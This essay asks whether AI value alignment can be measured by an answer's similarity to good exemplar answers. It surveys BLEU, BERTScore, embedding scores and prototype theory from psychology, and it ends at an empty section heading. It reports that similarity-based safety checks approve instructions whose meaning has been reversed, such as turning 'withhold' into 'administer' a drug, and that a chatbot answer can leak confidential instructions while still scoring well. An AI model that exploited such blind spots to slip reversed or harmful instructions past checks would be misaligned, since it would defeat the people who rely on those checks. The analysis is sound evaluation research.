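# Can alignment with values be measured as closeness to exemplar good answers?

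## What it means to score an answer by its closeness to good answers

One way to evaluate an AI system is to compare its answers with ones that people have already judged good. Each of those good answers is an exemplar answer (researchers often say "reference answer"), and an exemplar-distance score is a number that rates a new answer by its closeness to one or more of them. Researchers have long tested translation programs this way, by measuring the overlap between a program's sentence and a human translator's. Some now test chatbots this way too, including on questions where a correct answer can still be a bad thing to tell someone. Whether such a score can measure how well a system's answers accord with human values depends on how moral acceptability is structured, a question partly for psychology and partly for philosophy.

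Suppose a man's friend Ana has written a novel and plans to resign from her job on Friday to write full time. She wants to know what he thinks of the book. He thinks it is poor, and he asks a chatbot what to tell her. The evaluator has two exemplar answers. One advises him to give Ana his honest opinion, kindly, before Friday. The other advises him to ask what sort of comments she wants, then describe where he lost interest and find out how long her savings would last. The chatbot gives a third answer, which advises him to admit that he is no judge of novels and urge Ana to put off resigning until an editor has read the manuscript.

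Most people would probably accept the third answer, but it shares few words with either exemplar and leaves out the friend's own opinion of the book, which both exemplars include. An evaluator who scores by closeness must assume that whatever makes the answer acceptable also makes it close to the exemplars.

Evaluators want such scores as evidence of value alignment. Value alignment is the task of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values; people also use the phrase for how far a system does so. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) splits the task into a technical part (how to build values into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do) and a normative part (which values to build in). *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found their definitions of value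 alignment diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 90% treated values as measurable. (The annotators agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined value, so the 79% is uncertain.) In 82% of the papers, preferences served as a proxy for values, which usually meant recording which of two answers a rater picked. An exemplar-distance score uses resemblance to good answers as the proxy instead, and it too lets a researcher measure value alignment without first defining values.

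### Acceptable, good and typical

A score for an answer might measure any of three properties. An answer is acceptable if it is morally permissible to give. It is good to the extent that it is admirable or helpful, so an acceptable answer can still be mediocre. An answer is typical to the extent that it resembles most good answers.

An answer's typicality, permissibility and quality can easily differ. "Be honest, but be kind about it" is about as typical as advice to Ana's friend could be, and it is permissible, but it gives him almost no practical help. An answer that suggests he help her negotiate six months' unpaid leave might be better than both exemplars and less typical than either. An answer that copies the first exemplar nearly word for word, then adds that he should tell Ana she lacks the brains to write, is typical in most of its wording but impermissible.

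On its face, closeness to exemplars measures typicality. Reading it as a measure of acceptability or goodness requires a further argument. Typicality, acceptability and goodness are also properties of the answer alone, and the system may have produced that answer for bad reasons or for none. The capacity to give acceptable answers for the right reasons is usually called *moral competence*. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) contrasts it with moral performance, the production of acceptable outputs, which ethics benchmarks typically target.

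### The score in symbols

Write $a$ for the new answer, $G$ for the set of good exemplars, and $\text{sim}(a,g)$ for a number that grows as $a$ and $g$ become more alike. In its simplest form the score is the highest similarity between the new answer and any good exemplar:

$$S(a)=\max_{g\in G}\ \text{sim}(a,g)$$

An evaluator who also keeps a set $B$ of answers already judged bad can subtract the highest similarity to any of those:

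$$S(a)=\max_{g\in G}\ \text{sim}(a,g)\;-\;\max_{b\in B}\ \text{sim}(a,b)$$

In an invented example, the answer about the editor has a similarity of 0.4 to one exemplar and 0.6 to the other, so its score on the first formula is 0.6. If it also has a similarity of 0.5 to a bad answer ("tell her it's brilliant"), its score on the second formula is 0.1. The similarity can come from counting shared words or from comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts.

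The second formula is already used to score answers to questions of fact. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions designed to draw popular misconceptions from language models, each with its own true and false reference answers. One of its automatic alternatives to human marking takes an answer's similarity to the closest true reference answer and subtracts its similarity to the closest false one. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements by language models, gives the same formula. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting such statements, has a pass-or-fail version in which an answer passes if it agrees in meaning with any accepted answer and does not match the known false ones. The reference answers in all three papers concern matters of fact, such as whether coughing stops a heart attack, so people can agree on them without agreeing about what is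 morally right.

Scoring an answer by its maximum closeness to any exemplar means it can be far from the others without penalty. Some scores instead average the good answers into one point and measure closeness to that. This average is like what psychologists call a prototype, a summary of the members of a category that is often an average. Taking the maximum is closer to an exemplar model, in which people classify a new case by comparing it with stored individual cases. The choice matters for advice because the average of two sound but different answers may not correspond to any sound answer.

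Subtracting similarity to bad exemplars can determine whether good answers score higher than bad ones on average. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines a score that averages the embeddings of known-safe responses and rates a new response by its similarity to that average. Suppose safe responses average 0.5 on this score. Unsafe responses might average 0.3, or they might average 0.7 and look safer than the safe ones. The same set of safe responses is consistent with both cases, so it cannot show which one holds. Scoring along the difference between the safe and unsafe averages ensures that safe responses do not score lower on average, though it does not guarantee that individual responses are ranked well. Kadadekar's proof concerns averages, but the same problem arises when an answer is scored by its maximum similarity to any good exemplar, since a similarity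 of 0.6 means little unless one knows how similar bad answers are.

### Exemplars for the same question, or for other questions

An evaluator can score an answer against two kinds of exemplars, and the objections to the score apply differently to each. Per-prompt exemplars are good answers to the same prompt (the text a user gives the system). Pooled exemplars are good answers to other prompts.

TruthfulQA uses per-prompt exemplars, as do two 2025 papers. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues) trains language models by rewarding word overlap with a reference answer to each instruction. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) includes similarity to a reference answer among its "alignment scores". Kadadekar studied a pooled standard, the average of safe responses.

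Other schemes treat past cases as precedents. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues collected 33 questions that people might ask a chatbot about the law, asked 20 legal experts what makes a response appropriate, and used a language model to generate variations on the questions. Members of the public then rate responses for appropriateness from 1 to 5, and the judged cases guide a system on new questions. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), the decision-maker retrieves past cases and selects the ones that apply. This selection makes such schemes more careful than measuring only the distance between answers, because a person or system must first decide that the old question is similar enough to the new one.

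Two examples in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, show why that step matters (OpenAI, 2025). In the first, a user says that newscasters on television can read the user's thoughts. In the second, a user says the same, adds that it is becoming stressful, and asks why the newscasters might be doing it. OpenAI grades the same reply to both users, a gently curious one that raises the possibility of coincidence. The grade is "Compliant" for the first user but "Minor issues" for the second, because the reply does not address the signs of distress.

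If an evaluator puts the first user's reply in a pool of good answers and scores the second user's reply against the pool, the second reply gets the highest possible score for closeness even though it is deficient, because the two texts are identical. Comparing each reply only with exemplars for its own prompt avoids this. OpenAI's model answer for the second user offers sympathy, suggests talking to a clinician and gives a crisis line, and the curious reply that user got is not close to it. An evaluator with a pool could compare the questions as well as the answers, but then the score depends on judging which questions are alike. These two might be judged alike, since the second user expresses distress in only one short sentence.

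### Why anyone would want such a score

The plainest reason to score answers by their closeness to good ones is price. Lee and colleagues estimate that a reference-based score costs about half a cent per sample, compared with an earlier estimate of 67 cents for a human preference judgment. Chang and colleagues report that their word-overlap score runs up to 48 times faster than a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. But the half-cent figure is for reference answers written by a language model, which nobody has necessarily judged to be good. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that high-quality references for complex, open-ended tasks can cost more than preference judgments.

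The score is also repeatable, because the same texts and similarity function give the same number whoever runs the calculation. A critic can look up which exemplar produced it. Using only good exemplars also avoids the need for unsafe examples, which Kadadekar points out can be sensitive, incomplete or costly to collect.

The more philosophical reason is that it needs no agreed list of principles. People who would never agree on whether honesty outranks kindness may still agree on what to tell Ana's friend. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes reasoning from cases as appealing because it aims at agreement on particular cases where consensus on broader principles would be hard to get. Feng and colleagues more modestly propose using cases alongside principles. Gabriel doubts that examples of good conduct let anyone avoid moral evaluation, since somebody must still decide whose conduct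 counts as good. That seems right, but judging two answers to one question is still a smaller job than writing a moral code.

### Four assumptions

To read closeness to exemplars as a measure of moral acceptability, an evaluator has to assume four things:

1. Acceptability comes in degrees, or it is a threshold on something that does.
2. Acceptable answers lie near the exemplars, and unacceptable ones lie farther off.
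3. The distance counts the morally relevant differences.
4. A feature of an answer keeps its valence (the direction in which it counts, for or against) across the region in which the evaluator compares distances.

A yes-or-no verdict is compatible with a graded score if the verdict rests on something graded, as a pass rests on an exam mark. For Ana's friend, that might be how well the advice serves her. It is harder to find something graded when the question is whether an answer betrays a confidence, since it either does or does not. A defender could instead read the score as the probability that the answer is acceptable. Lin and colleagues treat truth this way. They give a statement a value between 0 and 1, which can be interpreted as the probability that it is true, and then apply a cut-off. This reading does not require degrees of acceptability, but it means that scores of 0.9 and 0.6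 differ in how confident the evaluator should be, and no longer show that one answer is better aligned than the other.

Scoring answers by their closeness to exemplars can produce errors in both directions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop's chatbot has confidential instructions to use empathetic language when it turns down a refund. A customer asks whether it can give refunds. In the compliant answer, the chatbot says that it can't and that a member of staff in the store has to approve them. The violating answer repeats this word for word and adds one sentence revealing the confidential instruction. So an unacceptable answer can be very close to an exemplar. An acceptable answer can also be far from all of them, like the advice about the editor, if good answers form several separate clusters and the evaluator has samples from only some.

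Whether the leaked instruction counts as a small difference depends on how the evaluator measures distance. The two answers share most of their words, but only one breaches trust. The measure therefore has to weigh what matters morally and ignore what doesn't, which ordinary text similarity was not designed to do. Two answers to the same question can score as similar mainly because they share a topic. The legal experts who worked with Feng and colleagues named considerations such as whether a game company's users include minors, which may take up only three words of a long question.

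The assumption about valence is the least obvious. A reversal is a change in a feature's valence from one context to another. OpenAI describes a user who has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to "universal truths", and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. Listing cheap flights normally makes an answer to such a request good, but here OpenAI marks the answer that lists them as a violation. Philosophers dispute whether the valence of helpfulness has reversed in such a case, or whether helpfulness still counts in the answer's favor but the danger outweighs it. Either way, comparing the answer with a pool of good travel answers would wrongly raise its score.

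Comparing an answer with exemplars for the same prompt removes reversals that come from the user's situation, but not those that arise within the answer. Persuasive writing improves an answer that gives Ana's friend sound advice, but worsens one that tells him to flatter her, because he is more likely to follow it. If the exemplars are well written, eloquent bad advice may be closer to them than clumsy bad advice, even though it is worse.

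## How similarity scores are computed and how well they match people's preferences

An exemplar-distance score needs a way to measure how similar two texts are. Evaluators mostly compare shared words, matched word embeddings, or a single embedding for each whole text. An invented exemplar can help compare these methods: "You should tell your sister the truth about the money". A chatbot might reverse this advice by adding one word ("You should not tell your sister the truth about the money") or give the same advice in different words ("Be honest with her about what happened to the cash"). A good measure would put the paraphrase closer to the exemplar than the reversal.

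### Counting shared words

BLEU, which researchers designed for testing translation programs, counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, it takes the share of the new answer's n-grams that also occur in a reference answer. An n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so repeating "truth" ten times gains nothing. The full formula is:

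$$\text{BLEU}=BP\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}w_n\log p_n\Big),\qquad BP=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of matching n-grams, and the weights $w_n$ are normally ¼ each, which makes the second factor a geometric mean. The brevity penalty $BP$ depends on $c$, the length of the new answer, and $r$, the length of the reference closest to it in length. Without the penalty, a program could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to match.

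| Matching n-grams | Reversal ("should not tell") | Paraphrase ("be honest with her") |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 10 of 11 | 2 of 10 |
| Two words | 8 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Three words | 6 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| Four words | 5 of 8 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0.74 | 0 |

The paraphrase shares only "about" and "the" with the exemplar. Evaluators usually smooth the formula so that one empty row does not make the whole score zero, but the paraphrase would still score far below the reversal.

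An evaluator can add more exemplars. Adding the paraphrase raises its score to 1, but the reversal still scores 0.74. Subtracting similarity to bad exemplars helps more. If the reversal is stored as a bad exemplar, its score falls to −0.26 (0.74 − 1), while the paraphrase, if it is not an exemplar, stays at 0. This ranks the two answers correctly, but only because the evaluator predicted the bad answer nearly word for word.

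### Matching words by their embeddings

BERTScore gives credit for synonyms. A language model first produces an embedding for each word, or piece of a word, which depends on the rest of the sentence. Each word in the new answer $a$ is then paired with the most similar word in the exemplar $g$, and the average of these similarities is the precision $P$. The same procedure in the other direction gives the recall $R$:

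$$P=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i\in a}\max_{j\in g}\cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{j\in g}\max_{i\in a}\cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the embeddings of the words in $a$ and $g$, and $F$ is the usual final score.

"Cash" can now match "money", and "honest" can match "truth", so the paraphrase scores much higher than it did under BLEU. But the reversal still contains every word of the exemplar. Its only extra word, "not", gets partial credit for its similarity to the closest word in the exemplar. Adding "not" also shifts the embeddings of the words around it, which lowers the score a little. The reversal would probably still score higher than the paraphrase.

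### One embedding for the whole text

The third method turns each text into a single embedding and measures the angle between the two:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If the embeddings were only two numbers long, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction would be 24 and the bottom 25, so the cosine would be 0.96. A cosine of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

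This method does not pair up words, so in principle one "not" could change the whole embedding a lot. Whether it does depends on how developers trained the embedding model, and we can only find out by measuring.

### Early scores for morality and truth

The Moral Choice Machine, which Jentzsch and colleagues developed in 2019, used cosine similarity to score actions. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) describes how it works. The user inserts an action, such as murdering people, into ten question templates, including "Should I…?", "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?". Each template has an approving reply ("Yes, you should") and a disapproving one ("No, you should not"). The machine embeds the question and both replies, then subtracts the question's similarity to the "no" reply from its similarity to the "yes" reply. The average of the ten differences is the action's moral bias:

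$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big[\cos(q_i,\text{yes}_i)-\cos(q_i,\text{no}_i)\big]$$

Questions about murder should lie closer to the "no" replies and so give a negative bias.

The two replies differ only in "yes", "no" and "not", so the result depends on how well the embeddings capture those words. The templates also mix permissibility ("Is it allowed to…?") with goodness ("Is it exemplary to…?") and count both equally toward the average, though a score for answers should keep them separate. Current language models can answer "Should I…?" in words, so researchers no longer have to infer a verdict from distances between embeddings.

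TruthfulQA's true-minus-false similarity score has a sounder design. True and false answers about whether coughing stops a heart attack will both mention coughing and hearts, and the subtraction cancels much of the effect of that shared vocabulary. But Lin and colleagues marked the answers by hand for their main results. As a cheaper substitute, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, which they called GPT-judge, to classify an answer to a question as true or false. Its training data were about 22,000 labeled answers, some of them the reference answers. GPT-judge agreed with the human verdict on 90–96% of answers from models it had not seen in training, and on 89.5% of answers written by a person.

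### The best case for word overlap

BLEUBERI gives the strongest evidence that crude word overlap can match people's preferences. Chang and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two chatbots' answers to their prompt and pick the better one. They removed ties and very short or long texts, sampled 900 conversations, and had several language models write reference answers. Some models refused some prompts, which left 889 conversations. For each one, they checked whether the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score, which would happen half the time by chance.

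| Rule for picking the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B (a very small model) | 60.9% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
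| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives the larger reward model's agreement as 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results. If the lower figure is right, BLEU came within 1.4 points of it, and the larger reward model did worse than the smaller one. With 889 prompts, the sampling error on each percentage is about plus or minus three points, so BLEU was at least close to the reward models.

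Length accounts for some of BLEU's agreement with users' preferences. Always picking the longer answer beat a coin flip by 15 points, while BLEU with five references beat it by 24. But BLEU also reflects more than length. When one user asked for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English, the answer that gave 6.1 billion, as the reference did, got a higher BLEU score than one with wrong figures. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score matched users' preferences more often than either did alone, which suggests that the two measure different things. ROUGE (a similar word-overlap score) and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU.

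The quality of the references strongly affected how well the scores matched people's preferences. When a weak model's answer was the reference, the scores did worse than simply picking the longer answer. Across reference models, agreement also fell as the difference in length between the references and the answers under comparison grew (a correlation of −0.78). Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as those answers, against 1.6 times for Claude's. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams in a long text outweigh the informative ones.

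They then used BLEU as a training reward. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with above-average BLEU scores more likely. They used the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, from a pool of 50,000 that were mostly writing tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on four chatbot benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6. The same model reached 45.9 when trained on a reward model's scores and 35.3 when trained on random rewards.

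In a blind comparison of 120 pairs of answers, one annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-trained model's in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both annotators were co-authors. The BLEU-trained model was also more factually accurate on two of three question sets and about equally accurate on the third.

Some of this result probably comes from the references rather than from BLEU. When Chang and colleagues trained the same model to imitate the reference answers directly, for the same number of steps, it reached 45.8. Changing the references also had a large effect. In a smaller experiment, BLEU training reached only 34.6 with Gemini's long references, compared with 42.4 with Claude's and 45.3 with the dataset's own references, just under half of which were written by people.

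These results are only indirect evidence about moral acceptability. Chang and colleagues did not choose the prompts for moral difficulty. They sorted about 18,000 filtered Arena conversations by type, and about 4.5% asked for advice, while more than a third asked for information. They also dropped 11 prompts because of refusals. That is too few to change the average, but permissible answers are hardest to write for prompts that set off a model's safety filters. Finally, users picked the answer they liked better, and it may be that both answers were permissible or that neither was.

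### Less favorable results

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) view these scores much less favorably in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, although Yapei Chang worked on both papers. They cite earlier studies in which overlap and embedding scores correlated poorly with human preferences on long answers. They also ran a training experiment on questions from a Reddit forum and two sets of written instructions, with reference answers averaging 185 words. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5.

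The share of answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 4 or better fell from 53% before training to 48% after training with BERTScore as the reward, and to 41% with ROUGE. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 39% to 6.5% with BERTScore and 9% with ROUGE. Four of the authors also rated answers to 150 prompts, but their ratings of the larger model did not fall. They gave a 4 or 5 to 38% of its answers before training and to about 41% after training with either reward.

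Differences in the references and the starting models may explain why BLEU training worked and Li and colleagues' training did not. Li and colleagues used forum posts, answers from an older OpenAI model, and passages from web documents. They describe many of the forum answers as casual and possibly wrong. They also started from models that the developer had already trained to follow instructions, so moving closer to mediocre references could make them worse. Chang and colleagues started from models with less of this training, which had more room to improve.

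PrefBERT, another scorer in the same experiment, did much better. It is a small model that reads the reference and the new answer together and predicts the rating a person would give. Li and colleagues trained it on 19,000 rated examples. When they used PrefBERT as the reward to train the 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated 71% of that model's answers 4 or better, and the human raters rated 51% that high. PrefBERT still compares each answer with a good one, but it has learned from people's ratings which differences matter, so it is closer to a judge with a reference answer than to a measure of distance.

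*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a different task. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct a text from the numbers another language model computes while reading it. They graded the reconstructions by whether a reader could use them to answer questions about the original's gist and details. Training on BERTScore alone left BERTScore almost unchanged (0.424 before, 0.423 after) and slightly lowered the gist and detail scores. Training on the gist score raised gist from 0.25 to 0.36 and detail from 0.34 to 0.42, while BERTScore fell to 0.35. So the reconstructions preserved more information while scoring as less similar to the original, even though the task had one correct text, where closeness to the reference ought to work best.

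*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similarity scores agree with experts about which texts express the same idea. Experienced teachers read three comments on a student's work and picked the one that differed most in content, 640 times for comments on mathematical reasoning and 458 times for feedback on essays. The researchers compared these choices with those implied by each similarity measure, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement. On the mathematics comments, BLEU and a commercial OpenAI embedding both scored 0.650, the same as guessing, while GPT-4.1, asked to pick the odd one out, scored 0.541. On the essay feedback, BLEU (0.449) and the embedding (0.482) were slightly better than guessing (0.493), and GPT-4.1 scored 0.374.

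Those figures probably make the embeddings look worse than they are. Nam and colleagues turned the three similarities into probabilities with a formula that gives nearly even odds when the similarities are close. If comments A and B have a similarity of 0.9 and C has a similarity of 0.7 with each, the formula gives C only a 39% chance of being the odd one out. A measure that produced these similarities and ranked the right comment first every time would still score 0.61, barely better than guessing. GPT-4.1 picked a comment directly, so the formula did not worsen its score.

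The researchers' test of style is more informative, though it used only two comments. They rewrote each one more formally without changing its content. Embedding similarities rose by 17% to 82%, depending on the model, while ratings from two language models changed by 5% or less. An evaluator whose exemplars share a house style may therefore reward chatbots for adopting that style.

### When one word reverses the advice

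Frias (2026) measured the problem in the sister example in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's test sentences, a typical reversal and its original had 72% of their combined distinct words in common, compared with 6% for a full restatement.

Frias compared such pairs using nine set-ups of text-embedding models on two tasks, measuring the probability that a faithful restatement scores closer to the original than a reversal does. Random scoring would give 0.5. In 13 of the 18 combinations of set-up and task, the probability was exactly 0, meaning that every reversal scored closer than every restatement. The highest was 0.04.

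The same study audited a safety check in working software. The check was meant to flag rewritten instructions that no longer meant the same as the original, and it did so when the cosine between the two fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none because their cosines were all 0.83 or higher. "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and the same sentence beginning with "Administer" had a cosine of 0.96.

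The check did worst on rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity, and less badly on negation. Both kinds of change can decide whether advice is acceptable. For example, a doctor's instruction with the wrong dose is worded almost identically to the right one. Frias also tested a ready-made tool from LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building AI applications. The tool measures how close an answer is to an exemplar, and marks it correct if its cosine with the reference answer is at least 0.8. Depending on the embedding model, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers.

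These results are compatible with the 74.2% agreement in BLEUBERI. Two chatbots answering an ordinary prompt rarely give answers that differ by only one decisive word. If one pair in a hundred were like that, a score that got every such pair wrong would lose only one percentage point of agreement. High average agreement is therefore weak evidence that a score can handle an answer that copies good advice but reverses its meaning, which is the kind of error that matters most in a test of values.

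### How far newer embeddings have fixed this

Embeddings capture negation to some extent. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original, the two best set-ups ranked the paraphrase closer 79–90% of the time. The set-up in the audited software did no better than chance on a broader version of this comparison. The choice of embedding model therefore matters, and some models can distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase when little else differs.

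When Frias put one of the two best embedding models into the safety check, it did no better than a coin flip on naturally worded rewrites, because differences in wording affected the scores much more than differences in meaning. A model trained to detect contradictions scored 0.83 on the same measure with Frias's first set of sentences, but only 0.53 with a set written separately. The study used only ten pairs of sentences per condition, mostly short software and clinical instructions, and a single annotator labeled them. Frias ran all the embedding models locally, so the results do not cover the largest commercial ones.

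Similarity scores may be even less sensitive to negation in longer sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, a sentence-embedding model, on a 44-word sentence about grants that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so reversing the meaning counted as a smaller change than adding emphasis. This is a single example, but a chatbot's advice often runs to several paragraphs, where one "not" is an even smaller part of the text.

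Research on models that match text to sounds or pictures helps explain why similarity scores can fail to match people's preferences. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested whether audio models place a request for a recording without some sound closer to a rewording of that request or to a description of a recording with the sound. A score of 1 means the two are equally close, and a higher score means the description with the sound is closer. An older family of models averaged 1.07, and WAVE-7B, a larger model, did little better at 1.05.

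*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that an image-and-text model does encode "not". Adding the word moved a text's embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction whatever the concept. The paper attributes errors with negation to how systems use the embedding. Cosine similarity would miss the change because it treats this shift like any other of the same size. If the two embeddings are equally long, a 31% shift still leaves a cosine of about 0.95.

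Researchers can also train embeddings to push negations apart. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes a text encoder trained this way. In one of its tests, the ideal encoder gives a statement and its negation the lowest similarity, and a statement and a hedged version of it the highest. That target suits many uses, but in Frias's audit, weakening "must" to "should" was among the changes that a safety check most needed to catch. No fixed similarity between "You must tell her" and "Perhaps you could tell her" can be right in every situation. In the sister's case, they may be much the same advice if the missing sum is trivial, but if she is about to sign a loan because of it, the hedge could determine whether the advice is acceptable.

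## How psychologists model categories with typical members

Even if a similarity measure never confused advice with its opposite, it would help an evaluator only if acceptable answers were close to the exemplars. Since the 1970s, psychologists have similarly studied whether members of everyday categories, such as fruits or vehicles, cluster around the best examples, and whether closeness to those examples determines what belongs.

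An older view, usually called the classical theory, is that conditions define a category, each necessary for membership and together sufficient. Some categories clearly work this way. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls a London judge explaining the crime of receiving stolen goods to a jury. The accused must have possessed the property, someone must have stolen it beforehand, and the accused must have known it was stolen. Any act that meets all three conditions is an instance of the crime, and on the classical theory no instance is a better member than another.

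### Typical members and family resemblance

People consider some members of ordinary categories more typical than others. In 1973, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate fruits from 1 (an excellent example) to 7 (a poor one). Apples averaged 1.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2, according to *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999). People are also quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit than that a pomegranate is, and they make more mistakes about less typical members.

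Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tried to explain what makes some members of a category more typical than others. They chose 20 items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and gave 400 students 90 seconds per item to list its attributes. They weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it. If 15 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, "has wheels" would add 15 points to each of those vehicles' scores. They called an item's total score its family resemblance, a phrase from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word refers to may share overlapping features without any feature common to them all.

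The more family resemblance an item had, the more typical other people had rated it, with rank correlations ranging from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. But in four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Some of the shared attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were too broad to define the category.

Rosch and Mervis used the same lists to explain why people often feel sure that a category has a definition. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, but the five least typical had two. The five most typical fruits had 16 in common, and the five least typical had none. Someone who hears "fruit" and thinks of apples and oranges will find many common features, and may assume that olives have them too.

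To test whether shared features cause typicality, which these correlations cannot show, Rosch and Mervis invented categories made of letter strings. No letter appeared in all six strings of a category, but some strings shared more letters with the others. In one version, students learning to sort the strings made an average of 2.4 errors on the two strings with the most family resemblance and 9.5 on the two with the least. After practice, they still classified the first pair faster (532 milliseconds against 765) and ranked it as more typical.

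When all the strings in a category resembled one another equally, students also ranked those that shared letters with a rival category as less typical and made more errors on them. This somewhat supports subtracting an answer's similarity to bad exemplars, at least if the aim is to measure typicality.

Rosch and Mervis also told their raters not to confuse typicality with quality. They explained that someone might prefer to own a Pekinese without thinking that it is the "doggiest" dog.

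The classical theory doesn't readily explain any of these results. If an apple and an olive both satisfy the definition of fruit, it is unclear why one should be a better example or quicker to classify. Supposing that atypical members have more features to check doesn't solve the problem, because people should then be slower to confirm that a chicken is not a fish than that a robin is not a fish, and Laurence and Margolis report that they aren't. They also warn against treating the lists as complete, since nobody bothers to write that a bird is an object. So the lists are good evidence about what people have in mind when they classify things quickly, but weaker evidence that no definition exists.

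Borderline cases are a separate difficulty for the classical theory. McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural categories* (1978), asked 30 students to make 540 yes-or-no decisions about category membership, then repeat them all in another session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about items such as bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions. A classical theorist can reply that a definition may be vague. As Laurence and Margolis point out, "black cat" has an obvious definition, but some cats are between gray and black.

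### The prototype model: joining the nearest average

Rosch and Mervis also described a study in which people rated how similar the items in a category were to each other. On a map computed from these ratings, items with more family resemblance lay nearer the center (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.95). This suggests a simple geometric model in which each object is a point in a space whose axes are features, such as size or sweetness. The model assigns a new object to the category with the nearest prototype, here the average of the category's members.

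With ordinary straight-line distance, this rule determines the shape of every category. Take two prototypes, $p$ and $q$. A case $x$ joins the category of $p$ when

$$\lVert x-p\rVert^2\le\lVert x-q\rVert^2$$

If we multiply out both sides, each contains $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which cancels and leaves

$$2(q-p)\cdot x\le\lVert q\rVert^2-\lVert p\rVert^2$$

The condition no longer contains squares of $x$, so the border is flat (a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three). It lies halfway between the prototypes, at right angles to the line that joins them. If $p$ is (0, 0) and $q$ is (4, 0), the condition becomes $x_1\le 2$.

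Each category is therefore convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. A point partway between $x$ and $y$ has the form $tx+(1-t)y$, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. The left side of the inequality at that point is the same mixture of its values at $x$ and $y$, so if neither value exceeds the right side, the mixture can't either. With more than two prototypes, a category is the area on the correct side of several flat borders at once, so it is still convex. Gärdenfors and Williams build categories this way in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, dividing the space into a Voronoi tessellation.

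When embeddings have length 1, the nearest prototype is also the one with the highest cosine similarity, because the squared distance between two embeddings is 2 minus twice their cosine. An evaluator who averages the good answers and the bad answers, then checks which average a new answer is closer to, divides all possible answers with one flat border. Any embedding on the line between the embeddings of two accepted answers must then count as acceptable too.

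Convexity depends on the choice of distance, however. City-block distance adds up the differences along each axis. Suppose one prototype is at (0, 0) and the other is at (8, 4). The cases (5, 0) and (1, 8) are both closer to the first prototype, but (3, 4), halfway between them, is closer to the second, so the first category is not convex. Gärdenfors and Williams note that categories built with city-block distance are still star-shaped, meaning that the line from any member to its own prototype stays inside the category. Moving a case straight toward its prototype therefore never takes it out of the category.

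### Are natural concepts convex?

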